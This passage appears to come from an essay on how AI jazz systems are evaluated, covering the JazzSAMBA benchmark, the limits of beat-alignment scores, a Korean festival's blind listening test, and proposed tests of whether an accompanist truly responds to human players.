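Listeners' reactions also depend on whether they know that AI made the music. In *Played by Humans*, an essay on the DC Jazz Festival's website, Jason Toney describes looking for new music and finding AI imitations. He usually noticed within seconds, but sometimes he tapped along for a while before becoming suspicious, and he always came away disappointed. A blind test would not have captured that disappointment, only the tapping. The audience at the Jazz AI Lounge knew it was hearing AI, so if anyone had measured its reaction, the result would have combined its response to the music with its response to the idea of AI playing jazz.

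Players can judge things that an audience can't hear, such as whether the machine followed when they changed direction, so researchers ask them to rate control and responsiveness. These ratings can differ a lot from enjoyment, as they did for the six musicians who tried ReaLJam. The ratings come from small groups, and they measure what the player felt, which may not be what happened. For example, a bass line that gets busier by chance at the same time as the pianist feels like a response.

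More control isn't always better in jazz. A drummer who does exactly what the soloist expects is easy to play with but contributes little. A low rating for control could mean that the machine didn't respond to the player or that it added musical ideas the player didn't expect, so researchers have to ask the player which happened.

There is no agreed way to combine these measures, though the need for one is growing. *Agents in Concert* (Brade, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a case study of bringing AI to the stage, describes a surge in performances with generative systems.

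### A benchmark made from jazz standards

Until recently, researchers also lacked suitable jazz recordings to test on. *JazzSAMBA* (Long, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), published in September, presents 76 standards that eight musicians recorded for the purpose on drums, bass, piano, trumpet and saxophone, with each instrument on its own track. The annotations give the time of every bar, chord and section and list the soloists. The chord symbols come from written lead sheets, so a researcher can give a model the same information a human player would have.

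The musicians recorded 50 of the tunes one instrument at a time. The drummer went first at a fixed tempo, and the others added their parts while listening to the earlier ones. Each player recorded two takes and chose a favourite. The whole band played the other 26 tunes together, also twice. Those performances are closer to a concert, but each microphone also picked up the other instruments. All the takes total about 16 hours, at tempos from 75 to 270 beats a minute.

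To show how the collection could serve as a benchmark, Long and colleagues further trained Wu and colleagues' streaming audio model on JazzSAMBA. The model had to generate one missing instrument's part for 60 seconds, with access only to the audio the other instruments had already produced. Some versions received only this audio, while others also received the sections, the chords or both, with exact timing from the annotations. The table gives beat F1 for the asynchronous recordings.

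| Who or what played the part | Drums | Bass | Piano | Horns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Model, listening only | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Model with sections | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Model with chords | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Model with both | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The human drummer scored far higher than the model, whose result may be even worse than it looks. With the usual tolerance of 70 milliseconds either way, the scoring program accepts any time within a 140-millisecond window around each beat. At 160 beats a minute, those windows cover 37 percent of the time, so a metronome set to very nearly the right tempo, with no connection to the band, would drift in and out of them and score about 0.37. At 80 beats a minute, it would score about 0.19. So unless the test tunes were slow, the model's drumming was hardly better synchronised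 than that metronome.

A musician who keeps good time can still get a low beat F1 score. The human horn players scored 0.29, less than the model's drums with a full chart. Horn players hold notes, rest and play across the beat, so a program hearing a horn alone often can't find the beat. The horns scored 0.78 when the band played together, perhaps partly because their microphones also picked up the drums, although the tunes were different too. Beat F1 is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of the same instrument, and it suits drums best.

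On COCOLA, the model seemed much closer to the humans. Its bass scored 60.4 with listening only, against 62.1 for the human bassist, and its drums scored 52.2, against 55.6 for the human drummer. But the human drummer scored lower than the model did on bass, so these scores can't be compared between instruments either. The benchmark also has no score for randomly paired parts, so it is hard to tell whether a gap of two points is small.

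The chart raised the drum score from 0.23 to 0.34 but lowered the bass score from 0.16 to 0.10. The most likely reason is that the chart supplied timing. Chords and sections normally change at bar lines, so the exact times of those changes show roughly where the bars begin. A recording with the drums missing has no drummer to provide that information. If the bass is missing instead, the drums already provide it, and the chart adds mostly harmony, which beat F1 doesn't measure. The chords improved the fit of the bass very slightly, from 60.4 to 60.6.

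This explanation is weak because a model that responded properly to the drums should have scored better than 0.16 on bass to begin with. It also doesn't explain why the bass score fell. That may be due to chance, because the test used only five tunes, and a fall of 0.30 on just one of them would lower the average by 0.06, which is the whole difference. A single tune is less likely to account for the gain in the drums, since its score would have to rise by 0.55. In the recordings of the full band, the chart again raised the drum score (0.26 to 0.31) and lowered the bass score (0.12 to 0.07), but that test had only three tunes.

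These results probably underestimate what current systems can do. Long and colleagues tested the older streaming model, which had already done poorly when it had to keep up with other musicians, rather than LiveBand. The model also trained on ten-second excerpts but had to play for a minute, which gave errors time to accumulate. However, the test was easier than live playing in one respect, because a live system with a lead sheet has to work out when each chord arrives.

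### The curtain at Jarasum

The television documentary's curtain test at an earlier Jarasum festival was much less formal. According to the June 2024 newspaper column by the jazz critic 남무성 (Nam Moo-sung), the audience heard performances labelled A and B, chose the one they liked better, and only narrowly favoured the musicians over the AI. Nam was surprised by how perfectly the AI handled swing and syncopation, and the musicians admitted they hadn't expected it to be so good.

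The column gives no vote count, and a narrow win could easily be luck. If 100 people had no preference, one side would still get at least 55 votes about 37 percent of the time. With 1,000 people, a 550 to 450 split would be strong evidence of a real preference. The audience was also comparing two different performances, so some people may have voted based on the tune or the sound mix.

The test shows that a machine could already please a festival crowd before June 2024. We can't learn much about Scott or DeepPocket from it, because the AI in the test didn't have to follow anyone.

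### Responding to the moment

Nam Moo-sung was impressed but not persuaded. He argues in the column that jazz is a matter of live feeling, and that a machine knows pitch but not emotion and can't vary its playing to suit the situation. He doesn't think AI can do what human players do when they read one another and react from moment to moment, sometimes seeming lost for an instant before coming back together to cheers from the audience.

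The claim about reacting is easier to check, and taken literally it is wrong. GenJam was responding to a trumpeter's phrases in the 1990s. In the adversarial-training study, musicians changed key halfway through an improvisation and rated the best system above its rivals for how fast it adapted. Press accounts, all of which derive from KAIST, describe DeepPocket doing something similar with three pianists.

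But Nam Moo-sung could reply that changing when the other player changes is a low standard, since a program that played louder whenever the pianist did would meet it. For a band to recover after nearly falling apart, as he describes, each player must notice the problem, guess how the others will respond and choose something that helps. None of the published tests deliberately creates such a moment. Exposure bias suggests that recovering would be difficult for many models, which have learned from polished recordings.

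The wrong-song test in the streaming study also gives his objection some support, because models that had to work ahead made almost no use of the other players. Listeners to a short excerpt might not notice, particularly if the human musicians adjusted to the machine. So his objection applies to some systems and not others, and listeners can't tell which kind they are hearing from a good performance alone.

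### Pitch without feeling

His claim about emotion is that the machine feels nothing and that people can hear this in the music. No concert can test whether the machine feels anything, but the idea that people can hear the lack of feeling has consequences that can be checked.

Nam Moo-sung quotes Thelonious Monk as saying that all the notes are already on the keyboard, but a note sounds different if you mean it. This can't be literally true of a single note on a Disklavier, because the piano receives only MIDI commands and plays the same commands the same way whether they came from Monk or from a program. Any meaning that reaches the listener must come through the choice, timing and loudness of the notes, or through what the listener knows about the player, and a machine can get the choice and timing right without feeling anything.

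It can also sound cold because of the instrument. The Disklavier that Goebl and Bresin measured played loud notes too softly and soft notes too loudly, so even a passionate human pianist's recording would have had less contrast between loud and soft when played back on it.

The curtain test is slight evidence against the idea that people can hear the lack of feeling, because the musicians should have won easily if it were obvious. At the National Gugak Orchestra's concert in June 2026, people in the audience could be heard holding back tears during a song that Jieum had composed and sung, according to 고승희 of Herald Business. But the words came from messages that audience members had written to themselves, and human musicians arranged and played the accompaniment. 고승희 suggests that people were moved by hearing their own words. So a machine's involvement doesn't prevent an emotional response,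 but the machine's melody may not have caused this one.

Musicians in that project complained to 고승희 that Jieum's pieces were smooth but monotonous, and that its singing was more emotional than a human singer's would be. Jieum had learned the signs of emotion and used too many of them, which is a somewhat different fault from the coldness Nam Moo-sung describes. It still supports his remark that sad or happy AI music is only a pattern, though some human singers have the same problem.

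His best reply is that what people know about the performer is a legitimate part of listening. Toney enjoyed the music until he suspected where it came from, and calling his disappointment a mistake would be odd. Many people go to a concert partly to watch someone take a risk and succeed. If that is what Nam Moo-sung means by feeling, improving the notes won't meet his objection, and a blind test is the wrong way to test his claim.

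### A test with a swapped take

Responsiveness is easier to test than feeling. Kritsis, Kylafi and colleagues had already studied an accompanist's ability to adapt to a soloist over a lead sheet in *On the Adaptability of Recurrent Neural Networks for Real-Time Jazz Improvisation Accompaniment*. The wrong-song test in the streaming study is closer to a general method, but a different song usually has different chords and a different tempo. A system could do worse with it just because the tempo no longer matched, even if it responded to nothing subtler.

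It would be better to swap two takes of the same tune, and JazzSAMBA makes this possible. In the asynchronous recordings, the pianist's two takes have the same chords, form and tempo, but the improvisation differs. A researcher could play each take to an accompanist, save the two bass lines that it produces, and then score all four combinations of piano and bass. The numbers here are made up:

| | Bass made for take 1 | Bass made for take 2 |
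|---|---|---|
| Piano take 1 | 62 | 60 |
| Piano take 2 | 59 | 61 |

responsiveness = (62 + 61 − 60 − 59) / 2 = 2

Each bass line scores higher with the take it was made for than with the other take, by two points on average. A system that followed only the chart might score 62 in all four boxes, so its responsiveness would be 0. An ordinary benchmark scores each bass line only with the take it was made for, so it would still rank the chart-only system first, with 62 against the responsive system's average of 61.5. The researcher would need to repeat the test with many tunes and run the system several times on each take, because models choose notes partly at random.

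The recordings of the full band could provide a human standard for comparison. The researcher would pair the bassist from one take with the pianist from the other, aligned bar by bar. But the bassist's microphone also picked up the piano, so a program could use the leaked sound to tell which parts were recorded together, making the humans look more responsive than they were. Long and colleagues supply versions with less leakage, which would help.

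This test still wouldn't show that the responses were good, and COCOLA may miss a response that consists of a well-placed silence. The pianist also can't respond to the machine in a recording, but could in a live test. A pianist would play 20 choruses at a fixed tempo, and a coin toss before each one would decide whether the system generated its accompaniment live or replayed what it had generated for an earlier chorus. After each chorus, the pianist would guess which it was. Random guessing would give ten correct answers on average, and 15 or more only about 2 percent of the time. The pianist could use sudden stops or strange chords to test whether the system was responding.

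To test whether Scott's solos take up the previous player's ideas, listeners could hear one Scott solo along with two human solos on the same tune, only one of which Scott had been given as input, and pick which one that was. If they were right no more than half the time, Scott's solos might still be good, but they wouldn't noticeably reflect the previous player's. KAIST could run this test without another festival if it kept recordings of the human solos at Jarasum and can still run the software.
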